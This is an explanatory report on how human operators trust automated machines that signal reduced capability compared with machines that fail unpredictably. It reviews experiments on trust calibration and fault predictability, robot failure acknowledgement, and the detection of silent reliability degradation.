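# How human operators trust machines that report reduced capability and machines that fail unpredictably

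## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It concerns how much the people who oversee a machine rely on it, and whether they do so at the right times. Some partly automated machines signal when they are working below their normal capability, through a lamp, a message or a confidence figure. Others fail at moments nobody can foresee.

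In an invented example, two machines inspect metal parts for scratches. Each judges 1,000 parts in a shift and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The machine at station A has a lens that fogs during the same hour of every shift. In that hour it judges 200 parts and gets 42 wrong; over the other 800 it makes 8 errors. An amber lamp is lit while the lens is fogged. The machine at station B has a loose cable and no lamp. It also makes 42 of its errors over 200 parts, but those 200 come in short bursts scattered through the shift.

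The operator at each station has time to re-inspect 200 parts, and a second look always finds any error. At station A, the operator re-inspects the 200 parts that went through while the lamp was lit and catches 42 errors. At station B, the operator has no signal showing which parts to check, so spreads the checks over the shift and can expect to catch about 10. As a result, 8 wrong verdicts get through at A and about 40 at B, though a data sheet would list the two machines as equally reliable.

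The example looks like a strong argument for machines that announce a degraded state, meaning a period of reduced capability. Researchers run experiments because real operators may not behave as neatly as the example suggests. The two stations also differ in a second way, since the fog comes at predictable times while the cable fails unpredictably.

### The operator as supervisor

Both operators are doing what engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from the analogy with a supervisor of human staff, who gives general directions and receives summaries. In a repeating cycle, the operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes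 when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only over long ones.

The two differences between the stations affect different parts of this cycle. A lamp helps operators with monitoring from their first shift, while a timetable helps only those who have learned it and can plan around it.

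No supervisor can attend to everything in a complex, partly automated system, so operators decide how much to check based on what they believe about the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that this depends on how trustworthy the operator perceives the machine to be, whether or not that perception is accurate. An operator who doesn't trust the machine may spend a great deal of time checking low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy also separate an operator's judgement of how a system performs from their judgement of the system's reports on its own performance. An operator can therefore trust a machine's warning light far more than the machine itself.

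### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust that most of this research uses. Trust is the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator would not need trust if they could see at a glance whether every verdict was right, or if they had nothing to lose from a wrong one.

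Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the machine or accepting its output. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be exposed to risk, or the state of being exposed to it. Lee and See organise these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

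Their model joins these steps into a loop. The operator learns about the machine by watching it, reading its display and listening to colleagues. This information may concern performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) or purpose (what its designers built it for). The amber lamp gives information about present performance. Knowing that the lens fogs is process information, which would still be useful if the lamp's bulb burned out. Operators turn such information into trust partly by reasoning and partly by putting the machine into a familiar category, but Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response.

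Trust then combines with workload, the effort of engaging the machine, perceived risk, and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided to shape whether the operator intends to rely on the machine. Lack of time or a wrong setting can still prevent the operator from acting on that intention. What the operator does then determines how much of the machine's performance they see, which affects their later trust. Someone who switches off an automatic pump controller cannot find out whether it has improved. Someone who stops re-inspecting parts will notice fewer of the machine's errors and may trust it more as a result.

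A trust rating therefore cannot substitute for a record of behaviour. An operator who distrusts the inspection machine may accept its verdicts anyway because the line is moving too fast to check them. Another may trust the machine completely but still check its verdicts because the plant's rules require it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, point out that researchers have sometimes treated trust and dependence (their word for what Lee and See call reliance) as the same thing, although different factors can affect each.

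Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. For behaviour there are several measures, and they do not all capture the same act. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five that suit aviation:

- compliance, or following the automation's recommendations;
- delegation, or giving it a task that the operator could do by hand;
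- intervention, or overriding it, even when it is right;
- reliance, in the narrow sense of making no attempt to override it, even when it is wrong;
- response time after a prompt or alert.

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), a driving simulator study, notes that filling in questionnaires can interfere with the main task. Asking after the trial avoids the interruption, but it gives a single score for a period in which the machine may have alternated between working well and working badly. This is a serious limitation when studying degraded states.

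### Calibration, resolution, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis and the machine's capability on the horizontal axis. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

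The inspection machines show why both are necessary. Suppose, as a crude stand-in for trust, that each operator estimates the chance that the next verdict is right. The true chance is 99% in good periods and 79% in bad ones, with an average of 95%. An operator who always estimates 95% is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, trusting the machine slightly too little for the 800 parts inspected in good periods and far too much for the 200 inspected in bad ones. A status report, meaning any signal from a machine about its own current capability, can correct this without changing the operator's average trust, in which case an experiment that compared only average ratings would find no effect.

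Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for trust that follows a machine's capability from moment to moment, and "functional specificity" for trust that attaches to one component or mode instead of the whole system. In this report, "resolution" also covers temporal specificity, because a degraded state is a difference in capability between one moment and another.

When operators trust a machine more or less than its capability warrants, they may rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for these errors. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. The operator with the flat 95% could commit both in one shift, passing parts unchecked while the lens is fogged and re-inspecting sound ones while it is clear. An operator can misuse a machine without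 overtrusting it, as the hurried operator does by accepting verdicts from a machine they distrust.

### Four cases where the usual comparison has two

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a failure signaled when the system detects the loss of service and gives a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. A system in a degraded mode still offers part of its service, and the reduction can range from minor to a safe shutdown. The mechanism that detects lost service can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning. Whether a failure is signaled is separate from whether it follows a pattern, since a machine can signal a fault that nobody could have predicted and fail to signal one that happens every day at noon.

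Human factors researchers have defined "failure" less carefully. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the field has explained the term so little that it is unclear which failures suit an experiment. A reply, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), emphasizes how the interface conveys the automation's state, including in cases where the automation performs as designed and an accident or near-accident still follows. That is a good reason to treat announcement as a separate variable from whatever has gone wrong inside the machine.

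The two variables combine to give four cases. A steady fault here is one that an operator can learn to expect, because it is always present or returns in the same conditions. An intermittent fault comes and goes without a pattern the operator can see. The table shows the four cases for the inspection stations, with the number of errors an ideal operator would catch in 200 checks.

| | Announced | Unannounced |
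|---|---|---|
| **Steady fault** | Fogged lens with a lamp. The operator can go by the lamp or by the clock. Catches 42. | Fogged lens without a lamp. The operator can go by the clock, after discovering the pattern. Catches 42 from then on. |
| **Intermittent fault** | Loose cable with a lamp that lights in each burst. The operator cannot plan but can respond. Catches 42. | Loose cable without a lamp. The operator has nothing to go by. Catches about 10. |

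The popular comparison between a machine that reports reduced capability and one that fails unpredictably sets the announced fog against the unannounced cable. These are opposite corners of the table, differing in both predictability and announcement, and the gap between them is 32 errors. In this idealised arithmetic, removing the lamp from the fogged machine adds no errors if the operator knows the timetable, while adding a lamp to the machine with the loose cable prevents all 32. The lamp's effect therefore depends on whether the operator can already predict the fault. An experiment that tested only the two corners could not reveal this, or even show whether announcement had any effect.

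Outside the laboratory, the two variables are probably correlated. A machine can report only the faults its designers equipped it to detect, and they are more likely to have done that for faults they understood. Records from working systems will therefore tend to contain many well-understood faults with warnings and many obscure faults without them.

Some real faults do not fit neatly into the table. Silent degradation, a lasting drop in reliability that the machine does not report, is steady once it has begun, but its onset may surprise everyone. Regular timing is also only one kind of steadiness. A constant fault produces an error of the same size or kind each time, so it differs from a variable fault even if both are present all day.

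The lamp also affects what operators infer when they see no warning. Lee and See, drawing on earlier work, distinguish automation that indicates an abnormal condition, so that the operator acts on the signal, from automation that indicates normal running, so that the operator acts when the signal is missing. The amber lamp is designed to indicate an abnormal condition, but operators can easily come to use it as an indicator of normal running as well, taking a dark lamp to mean that all is well. At a station with no lamp, operators have no such reason to take the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well.

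### What a fair test holds equal

To find the effect of announcement, an experimenter has to compare machines that differ only in whether they report reduced capability. Similarly, to find the effect of predictability, the machines must differ only in how predictably they fail. At least three other things must stay the same.

The two machines should have the same average reliability, which is the easiest condition to get wrong. If the machine that announces its reduced capability also makes fewer errors, people may trust it more for that reason. This usually happens when the machine stops or hands the task back while degraded. It then makes no errors in that period, so it has changed what it does as well as what it reports. Matching the total number of errors may still not be enough. Lee and See hold that trust depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on what the operator expected,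 so the errors should fall at comparable points in the session, and both groups should be told the same thing beforehand about how reliable the machine is.

The stakes must match because they determine whether a status report is useful. Suppose the operator may now check as many parts as seems sensible. Let *p* be the chance that a verdict is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong verdict gets through and *c* the cost of one check. Checking a part is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*, which means *p* is greater than *c/L*. The chance *p* is 1% when the lamp is dark and 21% when it is lit. For an operator with no lamp and no known pattern, it is always 5%.

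If a check costs $1 and a missed error costs $10, checking a part pays only when its chance of error is above a threshold of 10%. The operator with a lamp checks the 200 doubtful parts for $200 and loses $80 on the 8 errors that remain, for a total of $280. An operator without any information does best to check nothing and loses $500. If a missed error costs $200 instead, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and both operators should check every part. If it costs $4, the threshold rises to 25%, and neither should check any. The lamp makes no difference in either case, so an experiment with very low or very high stakes could find status reports useless for reasons unconnected with trust. Complacency means checking less often than the failure rate and the stakes call for, so an operator who never checks a part is not complacent if checking does not pay.

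Operators of both machines must also have the same view of the parts, the same time for a second look, and the same other duties, so that they are equally able to check the machine. Some automation can be checked whether or not anyone relies on it. An operator can compare the output of a system that highlights possible targets with the raw image at any time but, as Lee and See point out, can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump. Parasuraman and Riley name workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and the salience of its state indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. Salience is a problem for this comparison because a lamp that lights up may make people look at the machine whatever the lamp means. One remedy is to fit the machine that doesn't announce its faults with an identical lamp that lights just as often but at times unrelated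 to the faults, and to tell its operators that the lamp carries no information about faults.

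## Predictable and unpredictable faults

An operator who knows how a machine goes wrong can allow for it, with or without a warning lamp. To study this, researchers leave out the lamp and vary the fault. The classic experiments used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation to repeat one of these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In this version, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 °C counts as product, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to turn as much milk as possible into product without letting the vat run empty, and can set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

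### How trust falls and recovers after a fault

Lee and Moray (1992) had participants rate their trust in such a plant on a 10-point scale after every trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Participants ran two pumps and a heater for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and could control each device by hand or automatically. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply at the two faults.

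The damage outlasted the trial on which a fault occurred. Lee and Moray predicted trust on each trial from trust on the trial before, the plant's output, and whether a pump fault had occurred. A simplified equation of this kind is

*T*(*t*) = *k* + *aT*(*t* − 1) + *bP*(*t*) − *cF*(*t*)

where *T* is trust, *P* is output, *F* is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise, and *k* is a constant. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of one trial's trust carries over to the next. Take invented values of *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 20 on a 100-point scale, and hold output steady. A single fault lowers trust by 20 points at once. On the next three trials the shortfall is about 12, 7 and 4 points, and by the fifth it is under 2.

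Lee and See describe the same process in continuous time with a first-order differential equation, in which trust moves exponentially towards its new level. The time constant is the time trust takes to cover about 63% of the distance to that level. It measures what this report calls resolution over time. An operator with a long time constant keeps trusting the inspection machine after the lens fogs and keeps distrusting it after the lens clears.

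Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the machine returns to its earlier capability, from chronic failures, which lower its capability permanently. After an acute failure, trust declines and then recovers. After a chronic failure, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In the invented example, a permanent fault would lower trust by 20 points on the first trial and by a total of 32 by the second, and the loss would level off at 50. But according to Jieun Lee's summary, the trust of Lee and Moray's operators was lowest when the fault first appeared and rose while the fault continued, although it did not return to its earlier level. The output term in the equation can account for such a rise, because operators who learn to work around a fault produce more milk.

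All this assumes that operators notice the fault, which can take a long time when the drop in capability is lasting and unannounced. Lee and See also suggest that trust may recover only partly because operators who have switched to manual control cannot see the automatic controller improve.

Yang and colleagues tested whether trust changes in the same way when failures are more frequent than two in 50 trials. They asked 75 adults to memorise pictures and then, in 40 trials, to pick the one they had seen from a pair. Participants chose, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct, and rated their trust. Failures changed trust more than successes did. The same failure also reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right. If this holds in other tasks,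 a fault that operators can correct should reduce trust less than one that ruins the result, even when the machine's error is the same size.

A fall in trust does not always change what the operator does. John Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on the pasteurisation plant. The second compared operators' trust in the automatic controllers with their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, a result that Lee and Moray published in 1994. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general preference for automatic or manual control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. On this account, a fault that greatly reduces an operator's trust may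 leave reliance unchanged if the operator has even less confidence in manual control.

### Constant and variable errors

Muir and Moray (1996) asked what kind of fault reduces trust most. They varied the pump's control, which either delivered exactly the flow the operator asked for or had a constant or variable error. They also varied its display, which was either accurate or wrong by a constant or variable amount. Combining the three kinds of control with the three kinds of display gave nine plants, which six male engineering students ran in the experiment that Jieun Lee later repeated. The students trusted the pump most when its control was exact, less when it had a constant error and least when it had a variable one. Trust followed the same order for the display. It grew over successive runs when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error was variable.

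Any sign of incompetence in the pump lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A fault in one function of a component also lowered trust in that component's other function, but not in independent components of the same plant.

Lee and See conclude from this work, and from a study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) on handling faults under time pressure, that a fault's effect on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size. A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large constant one. Lee and See also cite the study by Moray and colleagues as evidence that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below about 90%, though in other experiments the steep fall began at 70% or 60%. In the range where trust falls steeply, a small difference in average reliability could be mistaken for an effect of predictability.

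The usual explanation is that operators can learn a constant error and cancel it. In Jieun Lee's version of the plant, a pump with a constant error delivers 10% more than the operator requests. An operator who types 20 litres a second gets 22, and after noticing this can type 18.2 to get 20. A pump with a variable error delivers the requested flow plus or minus a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2%, or 0.4 litres a second at this setting. The operator cannot cancel this error because they cannot know whether the next one will be high or low.

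Statisticians write the average squared error of such a machine as *b*² + *σ*², where *b* is the constant part (the bias) and *σ* is the standard deviation of the random part. With errors measured in percentages, the pump with the constant error starts at 10² = 100 and the pump with the variable error at 2² = 4. An operator who has learned the bias can compensate for it, which removes *b*² but leaves *σ*². The first pump's squared error then falls to 0, while the second's stays at 4. From then on, the first pump is the better one to work with, provided that its bias stays the same.

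Learning also requires accurate evidence. Suppose the pump delivers 10% too much and its display adds another 10% to the true flow. An operator who types 20 sees 24.2. To make the display read 20, the operator must type about 16.5, which produces a true flow of only 18.2. Both errors are constant, yet the operator who trusts the display has replaced a surplus with a shortage. Only an independent sign, such as a rising level in the vat, would reveal the mistake.

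Prior knowledge can replace this learning. Lee and See cite Riley (1994) for the finding that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Telling a new operator at station A that the lens fogs in the same hour of every shift saves them several shifts of working out the pattern. This information is not a status report, because it comes from a person before work begins. Riley's finding also concerns reliance, and people may rely on a machine whose faults they know without trusting it more. Whether they are right to rely on it depends on whether they can correct for the fault. Knowing beforehand that a machine malfunctions at random helps them much less.

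### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Six students are a small sample for a general rule. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment twice. Twelve male students, seven of them from engineering, took part in the first replication. Lee dropped the data from three who let the vat run empty, and the other nine ran each of the nine plants four times. The second replication used twelve engineering undergraduates, half of them women, and one run per plant. Two also failed to keep the vat supplied, which left ten.

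The type of control error did not significantly affect overall trust in either replication, but the type of display error did. The table gives overall trust on a 100-point scale, averaged from the means Lee reports for the nine plants.

| | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump control** | | |
| Exact | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Constant error | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Variable error | 80.3 | 81.3 |
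| **Pump display** | | |
| Accurate | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Constant error | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Variable error | 74.9 | 74.7 |

For the pump's control, the average ratings ran opposite to the rule's prediction. Both groups gave their lowest ratings to the pumps with the large constant error, and trusted those with the small variable error about as much as the exact ones. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that a small unpredictable control error is especially harmful.

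Performance also fits poorly with the idea that operators learn a constant error and cancel it. In the first replication, operators turned 90.8% of the milk into product with the constant control error and 95.1% with the variable one. In the second, the figures were 83.6% and 89.2%. If operators had fully compensated for the constant error, it should not have reduced their output. Lee's explanation is that the constant error was larger. Nine of the twelve student operators in the first replication also said they knew there were errors but could not tell control errors from display errors. Operators can predict a constant error only after they have worked out what it is.

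Other differences from the original make the null result hard to interpret. Muir and Moray's students left the pump in automatic mode about 12% of the time, compared with 64% in Lee's first replication and 27% in the second. Operators who seldom give the pump commands have fewer chances to notice how it responds. Lee also set the pump's default rate at 20 litres a second, whereas a picture of the original plant shows 80. Lee suggests that larger numbers might have made the errors easier to see. A 2% error is 0.4 litres a second at the lower rate and 1.6 at the higher.

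The display results give the rule more support. In the second replication, the students rated their trust in the display separately. Their ratings averaged 74.8 for an accurate display, 73.3 for one with a constant error, and only 59.6 for one with a variable error. A variable display error also lowered their trust in the pump's control, from 80.8 with an accurate display to 69.0, even though the display does not affect the pump. A reading that was always 10% too high barely lowered either kind of trust. These operators seem to have been far more sensitive to inconsistent information than to inconsistent actions by the machine.

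In the second replication, Lee also compared trust in the pump with self-confidence in each of the 90 cases (ten students, nine plants). Students made an average of 19 manual adjustments in the 33 cases where trust was higher, and 45 in the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher. The time spent in automatic mode differed much less, at 31% and 25% respectively. Recording only which mode was on would have missed most of the difference in how closely the students managed the pump.

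### Errors that people can describe

A pump's error is a single number that the operator can estimate. Many other machines are right about some cases and wrong about others, and the person using them needs to know which cases to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between these two groups of cases an error boundary. They studied two of its properties. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description can specify where the errors fall. It is stochastic if the machine errs only some of the time on the cases that fit the description.

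Suppose the inspection machine gets 50 of 1,000 parts wrong, and all 50 are small and round. If there are no other small, round parts, the boundary is simple and fully consistent, and an operator who knows it catches every error with 50 checks. If there are 100 small, round parts and the machine is wrong about half of them, the boundary is just as simple, but the operator needs 100 checks to catch the same 50 errors. If the errors instead fall on parts that are small, round and grey, or large, square and scratched near one edge, 50 checks may again be enough in principle, but few operators would ever discover the rule.

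Bansal and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI adviser that inspected objects for defects. For each object, participants decided whether to accept the adviser's recommendation, and they learned about its errors from feedback. Teams performed better when the conditions under which the adviser made errors were simple to describe, and worse when it made errors only some of the time under those conditions.

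Predictability in this sense comes in degrees, between the steady fault and the intermittent fault of the earlier table. It depends on the operator as well as the machine, because operators differ in which features they can see. A rule about lens temperature would not help someone without a thermometer. Bansal and colleagues also measured team performance, while the pasteurisation studies measured trust ratings. The two can differ, since people could learn exactly when to override a machine, do well with it, and still regard it as a poor machine.

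### The same failure three times, or three different ones

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested predictability and acknowledgement in one experiment. Two earlier studies they cite gave them reason to expect that repetition would soften the effect of failure. In one, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions. In the other, professional dancers gradually came to trust an erratic robot as they learned its patterns.

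The 54 participants each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper too loosely and continued as if it were holding something. Eighteen participants saw the same failure all three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

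The robot's reaction varied separately. After one failure it continued without comment. After another it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing. After the third it named the fault, apologised, and corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or dropped a piece. Every participant saw all three reactions, in varying order.

Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. After that, trust did not differ significantly between participants who saw similar failures and those who saw varied ones (*p* = .36). Participants who saw varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but not after the third. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude from the direction of the averages that varied failures erode trust, but their statistics support an effect only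 on perceived intelligence after the second failure.

This is a weak test of predictability. Three failures give people little opportunity to learn a pattern. The failures came in every second puzzle for both groups, so their timing was equally regular. Participants also had little use for a prediction, since they had to wait for the robot to finish its turn whatever they expected it to do. By contrast, an operator at the pasteurisation plant who had learned the fault could respond by typing a different number.

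The robot's reaction had a much clearer effect. When it misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure than if it did not. Explaining the failure fully and repairing it did not raise trust significantly more than apologising vaguely and asking for help. An accurate diagnosis therefore seems to have added little. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the acknowledgement or the apology raised trust, because the robot never offered one without the other. When the robot froze, its reaction made no significant difference to trust. Many participants took the pause for ordinary processing time. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that drawing attention to such a minor lapse lowered trust, but the differences they found could easily be due to chance.

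The robot acknowledged the failure only afterwards, once it had returned its arm to its starting position. Participants could learn from the acknowledgement that there was something to fix, and some said that the silent robot had left them unsure whether to step in. Unlike the amber lamp at station A, however, the acknowledgement could not alert them to watch the next move more closely. The result is therefore evidence about repairing trust, but provides little evidence about whether an advance warning would help people rely on a machine at the right times.

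Such apologies also restore only part of the lost trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust in a robot during two construction tasks. In a delivery task, average trust was 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. It rose to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised, recovering 44% of the loss. In an information-gathering task, the recovery was 38%. Trust might have partly recovered with time alone, as it did after the pump faults in Lee and Moray's plant. Apologies can also backfire when they include a promise. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response.

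### Errors that ought to surprise people

Anthis and colleagues (2026) found that errors on easy tasks did not reduce people's use of a system significantly more than errors on hard ones. If unexpected failures do the most harm, easy errors should have reduced use more, because people expect a machine to manage easy tasks. A small difference may still exist, but a study with 577 participants should have had a good chance of detecting a large one. Easy errors may also have lowered people's opinion of the system without changing how they used it.

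Violette and colleagues (2026) found that later successes restored a system's perceived reliability after errors. This agrees with the recovery Lee and Moray saw after a transient fault, and it counts against the idea that a single unexpected failure does permanent damage. But perceived reliability is a belief about how often a machine is right, and trust and reliance may return more slowly.

It is appropriate for trust to recover once a fault is gone. But when a fault is intermittent, successes between failures are not evidence that anyone has repaired the machine. At station B, a long run of correct verdicts would increase the operator's trust while the cable was still loose, so the operator would be least inclined to check when the next burst of errors came.

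## Noticing a drop in reliability that nobody announces

Unlike an intermittent fault, silent degradation persists. Suppose the lens at the inspection station picks up a permanent smear. The machine's right and wrong verdicts look alike, so the operator can discover the change only by checking parts and finding more errors than before. But the machine made some errors even when the lens was clean, so one more error doesn't show that it has become less reliable. The operator has to judge whether the error rate has changed, which is difficult even for someone who reasons perfectly.

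### How much evidence one checked part gives

A machine might normally get 10% of its verdicts wrong, and 20% after a fault. An ideal observer knows both rates, checks every part, remembers every result and wants to know which rate applies now. Errors are twice as likely from the faulty machine, so each error doubles the odds of a fault. Correct verdicts are a little less likely (80% against 90%), so each one multiplies the odds by 8/9, and six are enough to cancel one error.

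Statisticians add up this kind of evidence by taking logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the machine really is faulty, each checked part provides on average

0.2 × ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044 nats.

An observer who starts at even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 needs ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, of evidence, which takes about 67 parts on average. The exact figure is somewhat higher because the final error usually pushes the odds above 20. A lower threshold would be quicker to reach but would produce more false alarms. With a threshold of 20 to 1, the observer will wrongly judge a sound machine to be faulty at most one time in 20, however long the checking continues.

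The size of the drop matters a great deal, and so does the starting point.

| Error rate before and after | Nats per checked part | Parts needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.044 | about 67 |
| 10% to 15% | 0.012 | about 245 |
| 25% to 35% | 0.025 | about 121 |
| 25% to 30% | 0.006 | about 468 |

A drop half as large takes almost four times as long to detect. A drop of a given size is also harder to detect in a machine that was already making many errors, because each new error is less surprising. The fogged lens at station A was easier to detect because the error rate jumped from 1% to 21%. Someone checking every part would notice after only about ten.

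Unlike the ideal observer, real operators seldom know how large a drop to look for or when it might have begun. They also have good reason to start below even odds. If only one machine in 100 has such a fault, the observer needs about 171 parts instead of 67 to reach the same odds of 20 to 1. An operator who can check only one part in five will see about 335 parts go by while collecting 67 results. At a 20% error rate, the machine gets 67 of those 335 parts wrong, and the operator catches about 13 of the errors.

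A correct status report gives the answer at once, before the operator has checked anything.

### How people did at the same task

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a drop in reliability has to be before people report it. It reanalyses an experiment that Tan, Xu and Ma published earlier that year, in which 60 participants looked for scratches on smartphone screens with the help of an automated aid. Each participant worked through 12 scenarios, which began with at least 60 training trials in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability was either the same as in training or 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Its errors were false alarms in half the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half. Participants checked each verdict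 and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable than in training.

The original paper found that people reported larger losses sooner and more accurately. When the aid had started at 90%, their reports came later but were more often right. For the reanalysis, Tan and colleagues noted whether each participant had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of each scenario. They then fitted a logistic model, which turns the size of the loss into the probability of a report:

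*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *βx*))

Here *x* is the loss in percentage points. The intercept *α* sets the probability of a report when there is no loss, and the slope *β* sets how fast that probability rises as the loss grows. Both vary with the starting reliability and the number of trials. The model also adjusts *α* for each participant, because some people press the button more readily than others.

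The detection threshold is the loss at which half of reports would have come in (*P* = 50%). That happens when *α* + *βx* is zero, or *x* = −*α*/*β*. For an aid that started at 90%, the published values at trial 20 are *α* = −5.120 and *β* = 0.327, which give a threshold of 15.67 points. By trial 100 they are −2.359 and 0.514, which give a threshold of 4.59 points. The 15.67-point threshold is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment saw a loss of more than 10 points, but it is safe to conclude that a typical participant would probably not have reported even the 10-point loss within 20 trials.

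Thresholds don't show how often people reported a loss that had not happened, but the same coefficients give the probability of a report with or without a loss. For a 5-point loss from 90%, the sum at trial 100 is −2.359 + 0.514 × 5 = 0.211, so the probability of a report is 55%. The table repeats this calculation for a typical participant, one whose personal adjustment is zero. The rows with no loss give the probability of a false report.

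| Starting reliability | Loss | Reported by trial 20 | By trial 60 | By trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |
| 75% | none | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |

Given enough trials, people detected the 10-point loss quite well, but the 5-point loss was harder. After 100 trials, a typical participant whose aid had dropped from 90% to 85% was only slightly more likely than not to have reported the drop. The ideal observer would need about 245 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 that this drop had occurred, so anyone who reported it within 100 was usually acting on weaker evidence.

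Participants also varied widely. The personal adjustments have a standard deviation of 1.9, which is large on this scale. For the same 5-point loss from 90%, a participant one standard deviation more cautious than average had a 16% chance of reporting by trial 100, while one who was one standard deviation less cautious had an 89% chance. The less cautious participant would also have reported a failure in 39% of the scenarios in which nothing had changed. A plant that chose inspectors for spotting silent faults could therefore end up with inspectors who often report faults that don't exist.

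### Why a good record delays detection

By trial 100, the threshold was 4.59 points for the aid that started at 90% and 2.52 for the one that started at 75%. The difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero at 20, 40 and 60 trials, and became clear only at 80. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to expect reliability and to put early errors down to chance.

Attributing early errors to chance is often reasonable. A sound machine with a 10% error rate makes two errors in 20 parts on average, and a faulty one with a 20% rate makes four. But the sound machine will make four or more about 13% of the time, and the faulty one will make two or fewer about 21% of the time. Four errors in 20 parts may therefore be due to a fault or to chance. After 100 parts the two machines are easy to tell apart, because a sound one makes 20 or more errors in only about one of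 every 500 runs of that length.

The thresholds overstate the harm of a good record. The threshold for the 75% aid is low partly because people using it were so ready to report a failure. By trial 100, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting one that did not exist. People using the 90% aid made fewer false reports and were better at telling whether a failure had occurred. A 5-point loss multiplied the odds of a report by about 13 when the aid had started at 90%, and by about 5 when it had started at 75%. For the 10-point loss, people using the 90% aid made slightly more correct reports by trial 100 and far fewer false ones.

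This is roughly what we would expect, since errors from a good machine are more informative. The ideal observer could use that extra information to answer sooner, but these participants seem to have used it mainly to avoid false reports, which made them slow to report small drops in reliability. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm a needless stoppage does compared with a missed scratch, and participants in a laboratory face neither consequence.

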